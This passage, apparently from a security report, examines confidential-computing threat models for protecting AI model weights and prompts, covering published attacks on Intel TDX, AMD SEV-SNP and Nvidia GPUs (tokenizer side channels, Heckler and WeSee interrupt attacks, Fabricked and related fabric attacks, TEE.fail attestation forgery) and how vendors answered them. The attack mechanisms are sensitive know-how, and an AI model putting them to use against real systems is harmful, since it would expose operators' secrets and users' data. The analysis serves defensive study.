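The tokenizer stores its vocabulary in a hash map, which sorts the entries into thousands of short lists. To look up "Hello", it calculates which list the word belongs to and reads through that list until it finds a match. In the researchers' example, it reads the entry for "PAINT", which is in the same list, and then the one for "Hello". The entries are at different places in memory, so a host that knows where each one is can see where the search ended. The host does this for every piece of text and reassembles the prompt.

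The host first has to find the entries. Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens was spread over 2,175 pages, and locating the entries took about six hours of sending prompts and watching the VM's responses. Their positions then stayed the same until the program restarted.

After that, the host needed to watch each prompt only once. The researchers tested 500 questions, using another language model to clean up the recovered text. They scored each result by how many characters they would have to change to obtain the original:

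| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original prompt | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Invented profiles that revealed full credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The tracing was hard for a user to notice, because tokenizing a prompt under attack took on average 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds with Gemma 3. These figures come from a VM with one processor core, running a program that handled one prompt at a time. A busy server with many users might be harder to trace.

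Moving the model to a confidential GPU wouldn't prevent the attack, since tokenizers normally run on the main processor. The host needs only the model's vocabulary, not its weights, and the vocabulary is usually public even when a company has trained its own private version of an open model.

Intel responded on 2 April 2026 that the attack relies on "architecturally permitted observation of shared microarchitectural resources". By this account, the processor worked as designed when it let the host see these signs. Intel added that developers could prevent the attack in software by following its best practices for side-channel resistance.

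For this tokenizer, Intel is largely right. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the hash map with an oblivious map, a data structure designed so that every lookup looks the same from outside. Lookups were 52 to 369 times slower, depending on the settings, but still took only microseconds, far less than the model needs to answer a short prompt. The map requires entries of a fixed size, so a developer who chose 16 bytes would lose some long tokens, though these made up only 0.045 percent of tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia text.

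The researchers tested only the lookup, not a complete tokenizer, and left more efficient designs for long prompts to future work. A complete tokenizer might still reveal a prompt's approximate length through the number of lookups. But the result suggests that tokenizers leak mainly because their developers never expected the computer's owner to be the attacker.

### Databases and programs that count

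Zhang and colleagues tested software that its developers had designed for confidential computing, and it leaked too.

Google's Project Oak includes a database lookup service designed to hide from the server which entry a user wants. In a test with 1,000 entries, the host could tell lookups apart by the pages and cache blocks they touched. It could also estimate the size of the entry from the number of blocks.

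They then tried two protected designs. One reads the entire database for every request, like the constant-time lookup above. The other is Signal's version of oblivious RAM, which keeps moving data around so that the locations it reads don't reveal which entry the user wants. The host had to say whether ten lookups were all for the first entry or whether the last one was for a different entry. A coin toss would be right half the time. The published scores convert to these success rates:

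| What the host observes | Full scan | Oblivious RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pages only | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Pages and ciphertext | 90% | 66% |

Both designs hid the lookups from a host that watched pages, but both leaked once the host could see ciphertext. The oblivious RAM wrote each item back after reading it, and the ciphertext changed unless the item's value was zero. Signal designed its version for Intel's SGX, and Zhang and colleagues stress that they can't confirm a weakness in Signal's own service. Their results show that following AMD's bulletins is not enough on Zen 3 and Zen 4, where a developer also has to apply the 2022 guidance on ciphertext.

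Full scans also become impractical as a database grows. Developers can sometimes add random noise instead, as the researchers showed with a program that Google uses to discover new words typed on phone keyboards. The program counts how many people submit each word and publishes only the common ones. It runs a loop once for each distinct word, so the host can learn how many distinct words there are by counting the loops.

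Suppose the host wants to know which of two web addresses a user submitted to a similar program. The host submits the first address 99 times itself. The program goes through the loop once for each distinct address, so it loops once if the user also submitted the first address and twice if the user submitted the second. In the researchers' test, the host could always tell which address the user had submitted.

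The researchers fixed this by adding a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average, so that one extra loop no longer stood out. That adds little overhead when 10,000 people take part. But an earlier stage of the program still leaked information through the pattern of memory pages it used, and the host could bypass the protection. They left that problem to future work.

Coding advice doesn't help if the program's author is working with the host. Some services let outside companies run small programs on protected data, inside a sandbox that stops them from sending the data out. Zhang and colleagues wrote such a program to signal data to the host by choosing which piece of memory to change. It transmitted 497 kilobits (about 62 kilobytes) per second without an error. A model owner who lets customers run their own code beside the weights would have to consider this kind of leak, even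 if the rest of the software was written carefully.

### Can model inference be constant-time?

The calculations inside a language model suit constant-time code better than the tokenizer does. A model that uses all its weights for every prompt reads them in the same order each time, whatever their values are. The host can see that the VM is multiplying large tables of numbers, but the sequence of addresses doesn't reveal the numbers.

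One exception is a model's first step, which looks up a row of weights for each token, so the addresses it reads depend on the prompt. Another occurs in models that divide their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A host that saw which experts the model used would learn something about the text. A developer could hide the choice by running every expert, but that would lose the computation saved by using only a few. In both cases, the addresses mainly reveal information about the prompt, not the values of the weights.

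The owner of the weights also depends on the code that decrypts them, the kind of program that constant-time methods suit best. The vendors' advice is therefore more workable for protecting weights than for protecting prompts, provided the host can't see ciphertext. If it can, both the values a program writes and the addresses it uses can leak secrets. Zhang and colleagues cite two papers that used ciphertext to attack neural networks inside TEEs. *CipherSteal* recovered the networks' inputs, and *HyperTheft* stole the model itself.

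### Why AMD gave Skyfall a CVE number

In November 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published *SKYFALL*, which shows that a malicious host can also recover data from a confidential VM through the processor's cache. AMD assigned the vulnerability CVE-2026-40671 and released a fix.

The attack exploits a shortcut that AMD's processors use to find data in the cache closest to a core. The data can be in any of several slots, and checking them all takes time. The processor therefore predicts the slot from a short code calculated from the data's address, and checks the full address afterwards. Different addresses can have the same code, so an attacker can choose an address whose code matches that of protected data. The processor then briefly supplies the protected data to the attacker's instruction. It cancels the instruction when the full address doesn't match, but by then the attacker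 may be able to infer the data from the timing of other instructions. Researchers call this a transient execution attack.

According to The Hacker News, the team found that if a host deliberately makes a VM fail to start, part of the VM's saved state stays in the cache. They used this to recover register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they altered a test VM to pause while the key was in its registers, but a real attacker could single-step the VM to that point instead. AMD dated its microcode fix 12 August and planned to give server makers the accompanying firmware in November.

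Constant-time code can't prevent the attack in *SKYFALL*, which reads the contents of registers, because any encryption program has to hold the key in a register at some point. In *TDXRay*, the host infers private data from which memory locations the program accesses, without ever receiving the contents of that memory. A program written differently would not have revealed this information. Because of this difference, the vendors acknowledge a vulnerability when the processor delivers protected data to someone who shouldn't have it, but leave the problem to developers when a program's own behaviour reveals the data.

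The distinction is sensible because it gives each problem to whoever can fix it, but some cases don't fit. The programs attacked in *CipherLeaks* kept secrets out of their timing and memory addresses, but still leaked them because of AMD's choice of encryption. StumbleStepping depends partly on how a program is written, but it also relies on an instruction count that Intel's defence leaks.

PowerHooK combines both kinds of attack, using transient execution to make the processor repeat parts of a VM's work. This amplifies small differences in power consumption until the attacker can extract bytes of an AES key. AMD described it as another way to exploit known vulnerabilities. It added that the attack on SEV-SNP needs access to the processor's power-reporting interface, for which SEV-SNP has a supported configuration.

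### Which exclusions were already in print

AMD's 2020 white paper had already excluded cache and page-table attacks, so its 2026 bulletins did not narrow what it promised about them. Intel's position dates from the early years of SGX, and Hornetz and colleagues confirm that its threat model for TDX also excludes such side channels. Intel had not promised a defence against single-stepping when it built one, so it withdrew no commitment when it declined to extend that defence to instruction counting and left the problem to developers.

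AMD's case is weaker for performance counters. Its 2020 table excludes only their use to identify which program a VM is running. Researchers have since used the counters to infer a VM's data, including cryptographic keys. AMD now treats that as out of scope too, although the table didn't exclude it.

The table has no row for visible ciphertext. By 2026, AMD could fairly call the problem "documented", but the documentation came in the 2022 guidance, after researchers had shown the attack. A customer who chose SEV-SNP in early 2021 based on the white paper had no warning that the host could learn secrets by comparing ciphertext.

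The 2022 guidance also supports AMD's later refusal to fix TEE.fail, and does so better than the table AMD cited in its bulletin. AMD wrote in the guidance that the attacker could be either a malicious hypervisor or someone with physical access who monitors the memory bus. This was a clear public warning about devices that only monitor the bus, more than three years before researchers built one for DDR5.

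Neither company has explained how its advice to developers fits with the main appeal of confidential VMs. Wilke and colleagues describe them as a way to protect existing applications with minimal changes, which is why cloud customers prefer them to SGX. An ordinary database or tokenizer moved into one unchanged is protected from a host that tries to read its memory, but the host can still watch how the program uses that memory.

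## Who is responsible for interfaces the host controls?

A confidential VM can't run without the host. The host decides when the VM gets processor time and usually provides its disks and network cards in software. It also delivers interrupts, which make the processor stop what it is doing and run a short piece of code called a handler. Before any VM starts, the host's boot firmware sets up the connections among the parts of the processor. The VM depends on all this even though the host is untrusted, so each interface is a possible way to attack it.

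After researchers attacked VMs with false interrupts in 2024, AMD and Intel attributed the problem to third-party software. AMD did take responsibility for fixing the flaws behind an attack published in 2026, which targeted its processors through their boot-time settings.

### What the VM has to check

AMD's 2020 white paper makes the VM responsible for protecting itself and its interfaces. If the host supplies altered disk contents or a strange reply from a network card, the VM's own software must detect it.

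Often that software is Linux, which traditionally trusts the hardware and firmware it runs on, according to Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the kernel's documentation. Linux developers expected attacks mainly from ordinary programs, and from outside over networks or USB. In a confidential VM, the attacker may control the machine it runs on. Reshetova and Bilbao therefore treat every interface to the host as open to attack unless the TEE protects it. These interfaces include device access, shared memory and interrupts that the host may inject.

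Reshetova and Bilbao distinguish malformed input from malicious input. Malformed input breaks the rules of the interface. For example, a network card that the host emulates might report a 9,000-byte packet to a driver that has set aside only 2,000, and a driver that doesn't check the size would then overwrite other memory. Malicious input follows the rules but has a harmful value. The host could give the VM the wrong time, which might make an expired certificate look valid, or feed predictable numbers to its random number generator. The timing of an event can also be an attack, and they give the handling of an injected interrupt as an example. Like Nvidia, they exclude denial of service.

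### Heckler and WeSee

Ahoi Attacks' *Heckler* (2024), a page by the researchers who found the attack, shows how much a well-timed interrupt can do.

Suppose a login program calls a function to check a password. The function returns its answer in a processor register, where 0 means the password was wrong. Before the program reads the answer, the host injects the interrupt that older Linux programs use to make requests to the kernel. The kernel handles this as a real request and puts its result in the same register. The login program reads that result as the password check's answer and lets the attacker in.

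The researchers used this method to log in to a VM through OpenSSH, a common remote-login program, and gain full administrator rights without having to decrypt the VM's memory. They timed the interrupt by watching which memory pages the VM used, a side channel that AMD and Intel exclude from their security promises. A side channel that reveals no secret by itself can therefore help the host change what a program does.

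In another version of Heckler, the host injects an interrupt that the processor normally uses to report an error, such as division by zero. Linux then reports that error to the running program, although it never occurred. The paper's example is a program that keeps a running average and discards any data that causes an error. The host can make it discard valid data, which biases the average.

WeSee exploits an exception that AMD created for its confidential VMs. The processor raises this exception when a VM needs the host's help, for instance to read from an emulated device. A handler inside the VM then passes the necessary values to the host and brings back the answer. According to a Red Hat bug report (Keshri, 2024), the host could inject the exception at any time, and the VM ran the handler without checking what had caused it. Because the handler moves data between the VM and the host,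 running it without a real cause can leak the VM's data or replace it with values the host chose.

### Who fixed the interrupt attacks

Intel and AMD acknowledged Heckler but, according to Ahoi Attacks, concluded that the vulnerability was in third-party software. AMD titled its bulletin of 5 April 2024 *Disrupting AMD SEV-SNP on Linux® With Interrupts* (Vulners, 2024). The CVE records name Linux too. Tenable's *CVE-2024-25742*, the record for WeSee, covers kernels before version 6.9, and Vulners' *CVE-2024-25743* covers the false error reports on kernels through 6.9.

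The fixes therefore came through Linux. Red Hat released at least four updates for WeSee between 22 May and 11 June 2024, and Amazon promised a new kernel for customers who run its version of Linux under SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD helped develop the patches, even though they did not accept the flaw as theirs.

How much the VM's owner had to do depended on the processor:

| Attack | Defence on Intel TDX in 2024 | Defence on AMD SEV-SNP in 2024 |
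|---|---|---|
| Heckler, false request to the kernel | A patched kernel checks whether the interrupt came from outside | The owner turns off support for 32-bit programs |
| Heckler, false error report | The hardware blocks the interrupt | No software fix in April |
| WeSee | Not affected | Linux 6.9 or a distributor's patch |

SEV-SNP had a hardware defence in two optional modes, restricted injection and alternate injection, which limit how the host can deliver interrupts. Microsoft's Azure cloud already used these modes, and Microsoft told the researchers that its confidential VMs were not vulnerable. But as of 4 April 2024, neither the standard Linux kernel nor AMD's own prototype supported them, so customers running standard Linux could not turn them on.

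That makes AMD's answer only partly convincing. In WeSee, Linux did run the handler without checking the cause, and only Linux could add the check. In Heckler, though, the kernel assumed that the interrupt arrives only when a program asks for it, which had always been true on ordinary machines. SEV-SNP made that assumption unsafe, and AMD's remedy was a feature that most customers couldn't yet use. Reshetova and Bilbao list "more tightly controlled guest interrupt injection" among the aims of confidential computing. Intel provided some of that control by default, since its hardware blocks the host from injecting interrupts 0 to 30.

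When a flaw is in the VM's own software, the model owner can require a fix without waiting for the cloud company to update anything. The owner chooses the kernel, and the launch measurement covers both the kernel and its settings, so a key server can be set to release keys only to VMs running a patched kernel.

### Why AMD's security processor relied on the host

AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon connected by a network called the Infinity Fabric. When a core or a device reads or writes an address, the fabric routes the request to main memory or to another device. The correct routes depend partly on which devices are attached to the motherboard, so AMD lets the BIOS set some of them during startup.

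XCA's *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks*, from a website by ETH Zurich researchers, explains how this became a security problem. The owner of an ordinary server trusts its BIOS and hypervisor, so letting them configure the fabric does no harm. SEV-SNP was designed to treat both as untrusted, but it still let them control some of the fabric's configuration. AMD's security processor also continued to rely on the fabric to deliver its reads and writes to the right place.

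Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) note in *FABRICKED* that Intel instead supplies signed software for each type of platform. They wanted to examine Intel's checks as well but found them proprietary and undocumented. The lack of published attacks of this kind on TDX is therefore weak evidence that TDX resists them.

### Fabricked

The security processor sets the routes to main memory and locks them before the BIOS runs. The BIOS then sets the routes to devices and is supposed to have the security processor lock those too. Schlüter and colleagues altered a BIOS to skip the lock request, and SEV-SNP still started.

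The researchers found that the fabric checked the security processor's requests against the device routes first, and used the memory routes only if none matched. Unlocked device routes were therefore a risk, even though SEV-SNP doesn't keep its security data in devices.

Suppose the table that records which VM owns each page occupies addresses 1,000 to 1,999 in main memory. The attacker adds a device route that covers the same addresses and leads nowhere. When the security processor writes the table's initial entries, the fabric discards them. Startup finishes without an error, and main memory still contains whatever the hypervisor put there.

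The table normally protects itself because it includes entries for the pages that store it. In the attacker's version, those pages stay writable, so the hypervisor can keep editing the table after SEV-SNP starts. The researchers used this to switch a VM into debug mode, which lets the host decrypt its memory, and to forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time, without physical access or code running inside the victim's VM.

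### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

The fabric also has a separate network for settings, which the security processor uses, for example, to load encryption keys into the memory controllers. The security processor can reach all of these settings, and the hypervisor only some.

XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) describes how a hypervisor can use that access by changing the fabric's routes so that some of the security processor's ordinary memory writes land on registers that control the settings network. The hardware accepts the writes because they carry the security processor's privileges. This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker gets a more privileged component to do something the attacker isn't allowed to do. The researchers used it to disable the check that keeps devices out of a VM's memory, then forged attestation and turned on debug mode. They blame both the routing and AMD's decision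 to attach the security processor's full privileges to memory requests that didn't need them.

Staleus exploits the processor's caches without changing the routes. A cache can hold a newer version of data than main memory does, so the hardware normally checks the caches whenever another component reads or writes that data. According to XCA's *Staleus* (2026), the hypervisor could turn off this check for the security processor by changing a setting. The security processor might then read an old version of a page from main memory, or write a new version that a cache later overwrote with its own copy. The researchers used this to forge the page that holds a VM's debugging policy and the data for its attestation report.

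XCA's *Mior* (2026) returns to the startup step that Fabricked attacked. The researchers redirected the security processor's writes to a graphics card they controlled, rather than discarding them. They believe the security processor reads back what it wrote to check it, and the card could return the expected values. The paper explains that this left critical memory protections uninitialized even though startup had passed its checks.

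The Hacker News reports that the researchers turned on debugging and accessed a VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, so its attestation reports described the harmless software. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding on. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, as well as a suitable device such as a graphics card, which the operator of an AI server could easily find.

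The researchers describe Mior as a separate flaw from Fabricked, not a way around its fix, since it also worked on firmware that predates the fix. An earlier attack, RMPocalypse, exploited the same startup step in another way. AMD's protections left a short period in which an attacker could overwrite the ownership table, and changing 8 bytes compromised the whole table, according to researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). Researchers published three different flaws in this one step of SEV-SNP's startup between October 2025 and November 2026, which is some reason to expect more, even on a fully updated machine.

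### How AMD answered the fabric attacks

AMD accepted Fabricked as a vulnerability in bulletin 3034. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes it to the security processor's firmware, which didn't check that the routes were locked. The motherboard maker's BIOS had failed to request the lock, but the BIOS is untrusted in AMD's threat model, so the missing check was AMD's own mistake.

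XCA reports that AMD also called BreakFAST in scope, and XCA reports the same for Staleus. AMD issued CVE numbers and fixes for all three, but customers can't verify the fixes equally well:

| Attack | Date of AMD's bulletin | AMD's severity score | Attestation value that shows the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | 14 April 2026 | 5.9 | Listed |
| BreakFAST | 12 May 2026 | 8.5 and 5.9, for two CVEs | Removed on 24 September 2026 |
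| Staleus | 9 June 2026 | 4.0 | Not listed |

AMD (2026) gave no reason for removing the values for BreakFAST. They matter because a machine without the fix can report a false measurement, so the key server needs another way to recognise an unpatched machine. The 9005 series, the newest servers in the bulletins, may offer an indirect way. A single firmware package, which AMD released to server makers on 26 November 2025, fixes all three attacks. The Fabricked bulletin still lists a version number that a model owner could require, although AMD doesn't promise that a machine reporting that number also has the other two fixes.

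AMD's descriptions also understate some of the results. AMD describes Fabricked as a threat to a VM's integrity, but a host that can turn on debug mode can also read the VM's memory, and that loss of confidentiality matters most to someone protecting weights. For BreakFAST, AMD does warn about the loss of both confidentiality and integrity, and adds that the attacker might be able to run code on the security processor.

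The disagreement over Staleus is sharper. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates the flaw as medium and argues that exploiting it depends on a race condition, which requires precise timing. XCA reports that the attack succeeds every time and doesn't require single-stepping. XCA's result is more informative because it comes from an attack the researchers built. Timing is also a smaller obstacle for a malicious hypervisor than for most attackers, since the hypervisor sends the security processor many of its commands.

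AMD also has a fix for Mior, but it was not yet complete in November 2026. The Hacker News reports that AMD listed new SEV firmware dated 12 August and planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Customers then have to wait for the server maker to release a BIOS update and for the cloud company to install it. A model owner who rents the server can apply the Linux patches for Heckler but can't apply this fix.

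### When the vendor accepts the flaw

These answers suggest that vendors accept responsibility for a flaw when one of their own trusted components fails, but leave it to the VM software's developers when that software mishandles hostile input. The mistakes can be very similar in both cases. In Fabricked, AMD's firmware trusted a BIOS setting without checking it, and in WeSee, Linux did the same with an exception from the hypervisor.

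AMD has applied the rule to small flaws as well as large ones. AMD's *Debug Exception Delivery in Secure Nested Paging* assigns CVE-2023-20573 to a flaw in restricted injection, one of the modes that could have helped against Heckler. The flaw let the host suppress a VM's debug exceptions, and AMD rates its severity as low. A VM has to handle bad input from an unfiltered interface, but AMD is responsible for mistakes in any filter it supplies. For the stack pointer flaw from January 2026, AMD likewise blamed its own inadequate access controls for letting the hypervisor change an internal setting.

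The rule does not apply to attacks that require physical access, so AMD excluded the attack on its security processor in bulletin 3033. AMD accepted BreakFAST as in scope because it may give an attacker the same control of that processor through software.

Other exceptions don't involve physical access. AMD took no action on the second stage of Shen and Qin's software attack, and Intel left developers to deal with the instruction counts that its own TDX module leaked. AMD also excluded the side channels in its quality-of-service features, although the host only observes the VM through them and the VM hasn't mishandled any input.

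The rule also depends on where each vendor draws the boundary of its product. Heckler's false error reports were a problem for software developers on AMD but not on Intel, because Intel's hardware blocked them. A customer comparing the two therefore has to ask which inputs each product's hardware filters by default.

### Whether these answers narrowed the promise

When AMD responded to the fabric attacks, it continued to treat the BIOS and hypervisor as untrusted, as the white paper does. AMD had dismissed attacks that require access to the memory bus. If it had similarly dismissed Fabricked because an attacker first has to replace the BIOS, it would have narrowed what it promises to protect against.

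AMD's answer to Heckler was consistent with the white paper, which had already told customers that the VM must protect its interfaces. But that instruction was too general to help much. To follow it, a developer would have had to work out that the host could inject a system request no program had made, years before researchers demonstrated this. The developer would then have found that Linux couldn't use the hardware protection AMD had built.

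## What does Nvidia's threat model cover when a GPU holds model weights?

Nvidia promises to protect model weights while they travel from the confidential VM to the GPU and while the GPU is using them. It leaves protection of the VM's memory to Intel and AMD, which both exclude attacks on the memory bus. Nvidia's August 2025 white paper makes this division less clear by listing protection against devices on that bus as a goal.

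### How the weights reach the GPU

The model owner encrypts the weights before copying them to the server, so the host's disks hold only ciphertext. The weights' safety on disk depends on the owner's encryption and on who can get the key, not on any chip vendor's threat model.

When releasing the key, the owner relies on Intel or AMD for the report about the VM and on Nvidia for the report about the GPU.

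The VM then decrypts the weights in its private memory, which the processor protects with deterministic encryption. In the white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the protection of this memory to "facilities provided by the CPU vendors", so Intel's or AMD's threat model statement applies. A network card or disk can't send the weights straight to the GPU instead, because confidential mode doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA, the feature for such direct transfers, according to Nvidia's operations guide (2025).

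The re-encrypted weights reach the GPU through a staging buffer, which is host memory that the VM and the GPU share, and over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices.

This encryption uses AES-GCM, which protects data much better than the memory encryption does. It mixes a counter into each message, so sending the same data twice produces different ciphertext, and it adds a tag that reveals changes to the message. The GPU keeps its own count of messages. If an attacker records message 41 and sends it again in place of message 57, the GPU checks it against the count of 57, finds that the tag doesn't match, and rejects it.

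Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that without the changing counter, a repeated message would look the same on the bus each time, which they call "unacceptable" because an attacker could learn from it. The VM's memory, which holds the weights before they cross the bus to the GPU, does have this weakness.

### Inside the GPU and between GPUs

The GPU keeps the weights unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in the same package as the GPU chip. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Nvidia protects this memory only with access controls. The GPU can set aside around 90 percent of it as a protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from reading or writing there. To bypass these controls physically, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which could easily destroy the chip.

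The host can also move a GPU from one VM to another. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that switching confidential mode on or off requires a reset, which locks the GPU's memory until firmware has erased it. This also protects against cold boot attacks.

Large models need more than one GPU. A trillion one-byte weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100, the main GPU of Nvidia's Hopper generation, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model would need at least 13 H100s, more than the eight that one VM can use in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection. In multi-GPU mode, Hopper GPUs encrypt the data they send over PCIe, but Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted for performance. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink as well.

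How much an NVLink tap would reveal depends on how the developer splits the model across GPUs. GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results, which can reveal users' data, but software may also copy weights between GPUs.

| Where the weights or their key are | Protection | Whose statement applies | What a device on the wires could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's disks | The owner's encryption | None; depends on the owner | Ciphertext |
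| Key release | Encryption to the attested VM | Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | The key, if the attacker can forge attestation |
| VM's private memory | Deterministic encryption | Intel or AMD | Repeating ciphertext, which can reveal keys |
| Staging buffer and PCIe | AES-GCM | Nvidia | Ciphertext, plus some unencrypted details about commands |
| GPU memory | Access controls, no encryption | Nvidia | Nothing without opening the package |
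| NVLink on Hopper | None | Nvidia | Unencrypted data |
| NVLink on Blackwell | Encryption | Nvidia | Ciphertext |

### Which physical attacks are "basic"?

Nertney and Mandakolathur don't define the "basic physical attacks" they put in scope or the "sophisticated" ones they exclude. They come closest when they list, under protection against basic physical attacks, the goal of stopping an interposer on the PCIe connection or the DDR memory bus from leaking data or code.

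By that description, the TEE.fail interposer is a basic attack, since it sits on a DDR bus and leaks data. Nvidia therefore aims to stop it, but only the processor's memory encryption could do that, and AMD and Intel (2025) both declared TEE.fail out of scope.

The two goals listed just before the one about interposers are to protect "all application code and data in the VM instance" from the host, so a reader has good reason to think that the interposer goal covers the same data. Nvidia could defend its wording by pointing out that the staging buffer is also in DDR memory. A device that records the buffer gets AES-GCM ciphertext, which is of little use. Nvidia therefore largely meets the goal if it covers only data moving between the VM and the GPU.

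Nvidia also had time to notice the conflict before its first edition in July 2023, because AMD had excluded active attacks on the memory bus in 2020 and Intel had published the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021. The August 2025 edition came out about eleven weeks before TEE.fail. In that edition's legal notice, Nvidia says the document should not be regarded as a warranty, so a customer would have trouble holding Nvidia to the goal.

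*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) takes "sophisticated" to mean attacks such as opening the package to probe the GPU's memory. That reading is sensible, but it leaves a gap between Nvidia's two categories. The voltage-glitching devices that researchers used against Intel and AMD processors cost $30 to $42, didn't require opening the chip, and weren't interposers on a data bus. A customer can't tell from Nvidia's labels whether the company would accept responsibility for a similar attack on a GPU.

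Hopper's NVLink raises a similar question. A device that taps it would be a bus interposer, which sounds like a basic attack, but NVLink traffic is unencrypted in multi-GPU mode.

The white paper is clearer about some indirect routes into the GPU. Under "side-channel attacks", Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential mode gives the server's remote-management chip only anonymous information about the card's health. The mode also disables a debugging port and the GPU's performance counters. Nvidia also offers a developer mode that encrypts data as usual but leaves the counters on, so a key server needs to check that a GPU isn't in that mode.

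### What Nvidia changed between 2023 and 2025

Nertney's 2023 and 2025 editions have the same two lists of attacks and the same goal about interposers, but Nvidia has changed its description of NVLink.

In 2023, Nertney named both PCIe and NVLink as connections that someone might tap, and wrote that Nvidia had built encryption into all the paths in and out of the GPU. The corresponding passage in the 2025 edition mentions only PCIe. That edition also states that Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted, yet it keeps the claim that anything entering or leaving the GPU "must be encrypted". Nertney had warned that early software might not support everything in the paper, but someone who bought H100s based on the 2023 description got less protection between GPUs than it suggested.

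Nvidia also loosened its requirement for AMD processors, from SEV-SNP in the 2023 edition to SEV in the 2025 edition, which only recommends SEV-SNP. This matters because AMD designed the original SEV for a host that isn't trying to attack its customers. The 2025 edition is inconsistent here too, since another passage describes confidential mode as relying on SEV-SNP or TDX.

Third, with support from both chips, the GPU could read the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, without a staging buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this feature as available for Blackwell in one place and as a future option in another. Gu and colleagues found, from the release notes for a later Nvidia driver, that Hopper and Blackwell both still depended on staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in February 2026. The feature would reduce the risk that software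 fails to encrypt something, but the weights would still pass through the host's memory modules.

### Rubin and Confidential Bare Metal

Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, simplifies the division of responsibility. On its confidential computing page, Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links among them form a "unified security domain". A trillion one-byte weights could fit inside that domain. Nvidia makes the CPUs too, so it can't refer questions about their memory to Intel or AMD.

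Nvidia doesn't say on the page which physical attacks the rack is meant to withstand. It promises to protect the GPUs' memory and the interconnects, but doesn't say whether the Vera processors' memory has the tags and freshness that Intel's and AMD's lack.

The same page describes Confidential Bare Metal, in which an AI lab runs its model on dedicated machines at someone else's site. The lab operates and verifies the machines itself, which according to Nvidia keeps the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary". That should prevent many attacks that require control of the hypervisor. But the provider still has the machines in its building, so physical access becomes its main means of attack. A lab considering the product therefore needs to know what Nvidia means by "basic".

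### Passing attestation with someone else's GPU

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation without breaking a GPU or stealing an Nvidia key. They used the key they had extracted from an Intel processor to sign a report for a protected VM that didn't exist, then presented a GPU report from a different computer "as if it were our own".

Nertney's description of GPU attestation helps explain how this is possible. The GPU includes a fresh random number in its signed report, and Nvidia destroys all other copies of the GPU's fused key during manufacture. The verifier can therefore be confident that a genuine GPU in an approved state has just produced the report. But the verifier relies on the software inside the VM to request the report from the right GPU.

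Suppose an attacker owns an unprotected server and has access to another server with a genuine confidential GPU. A key server sends a random number to the unprotected server. The attacker forwards it to the GPU, gets back a signed report, and returns that together with a forged Intel TDX report. Both signatures are valid and the GPU's report is fresh, so the key server sends the key for the weights to the unprotected server.

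Adding the GPU's identity to the VM's report wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker writes that report and can put any identity in it. In remarks quoted by SecurityWeek, the researchers call confidential VMs the "trust anchor" of Nvidia's system.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX. Two applications built on dstack, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without a TEE. They do not report a response from Nvidia.

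### What independent researchers could inspect

Most of what the public knows about Nvidia's confidential mode comes from Nvidia. A team from IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to check that information. They published a first analysis in July 2025 and a fuller one at the MLSys conference in 2026. They tested a single H100 attached to a confidential VM on an AMD server with SEV-SNP.

Nvidia publishes the source code of some of its drivers but not of the GPU's firmware or most of CUDA, the software that AI programs use to run calculations on the GPU. Gu and colleagues modified the open drivers to log the drivers' activity and intercepted calls from the closed software to a standard encryption library. They also read the shared memory from the host's side, as an attacker would.

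One experiment tested the firewall that is supposed to hide the GPU's control registers from the host. The researchers read the registers' entire 16-megabyte address range four bytes at a time, or about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94 percent with confidential mode off to about 0.02 percent (1,042 reads) with it on. The firewall blocks most of the registers, but Nvidia hasn't published what the remaining ones do, and the researchers asked Nvidia to explain why the host needs them.

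They also identified six routes by which data moves between the VM and the GPU:

| Route | What it carries | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Instructions to the GPU's control processor | Encrypted contents but unencrypted labels, which the host can read and change |
| Driver memory transfers | Small pieces of data for the driver | Encrypted, but the timing reveals whether a transfer is large or small |
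| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Encrypted; the host can see when a new one arrives |
| Unified memory | Commands for moving data between the two memories | Unprotected queue during setup, though the GPU checks signatures on the commands |
| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe GPU memory | Signed commands, but unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, users' data and the programs that process them | Unknown |

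The most serious of these findings is that the host might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder driver commands by changing the queue's position markers. Gu and colleagues describe this as a partial loss of integrity, but they didn't use it to extract any data. The host can't read or forge a command, though it can see where each one is in the queue and sometimes infer its type.

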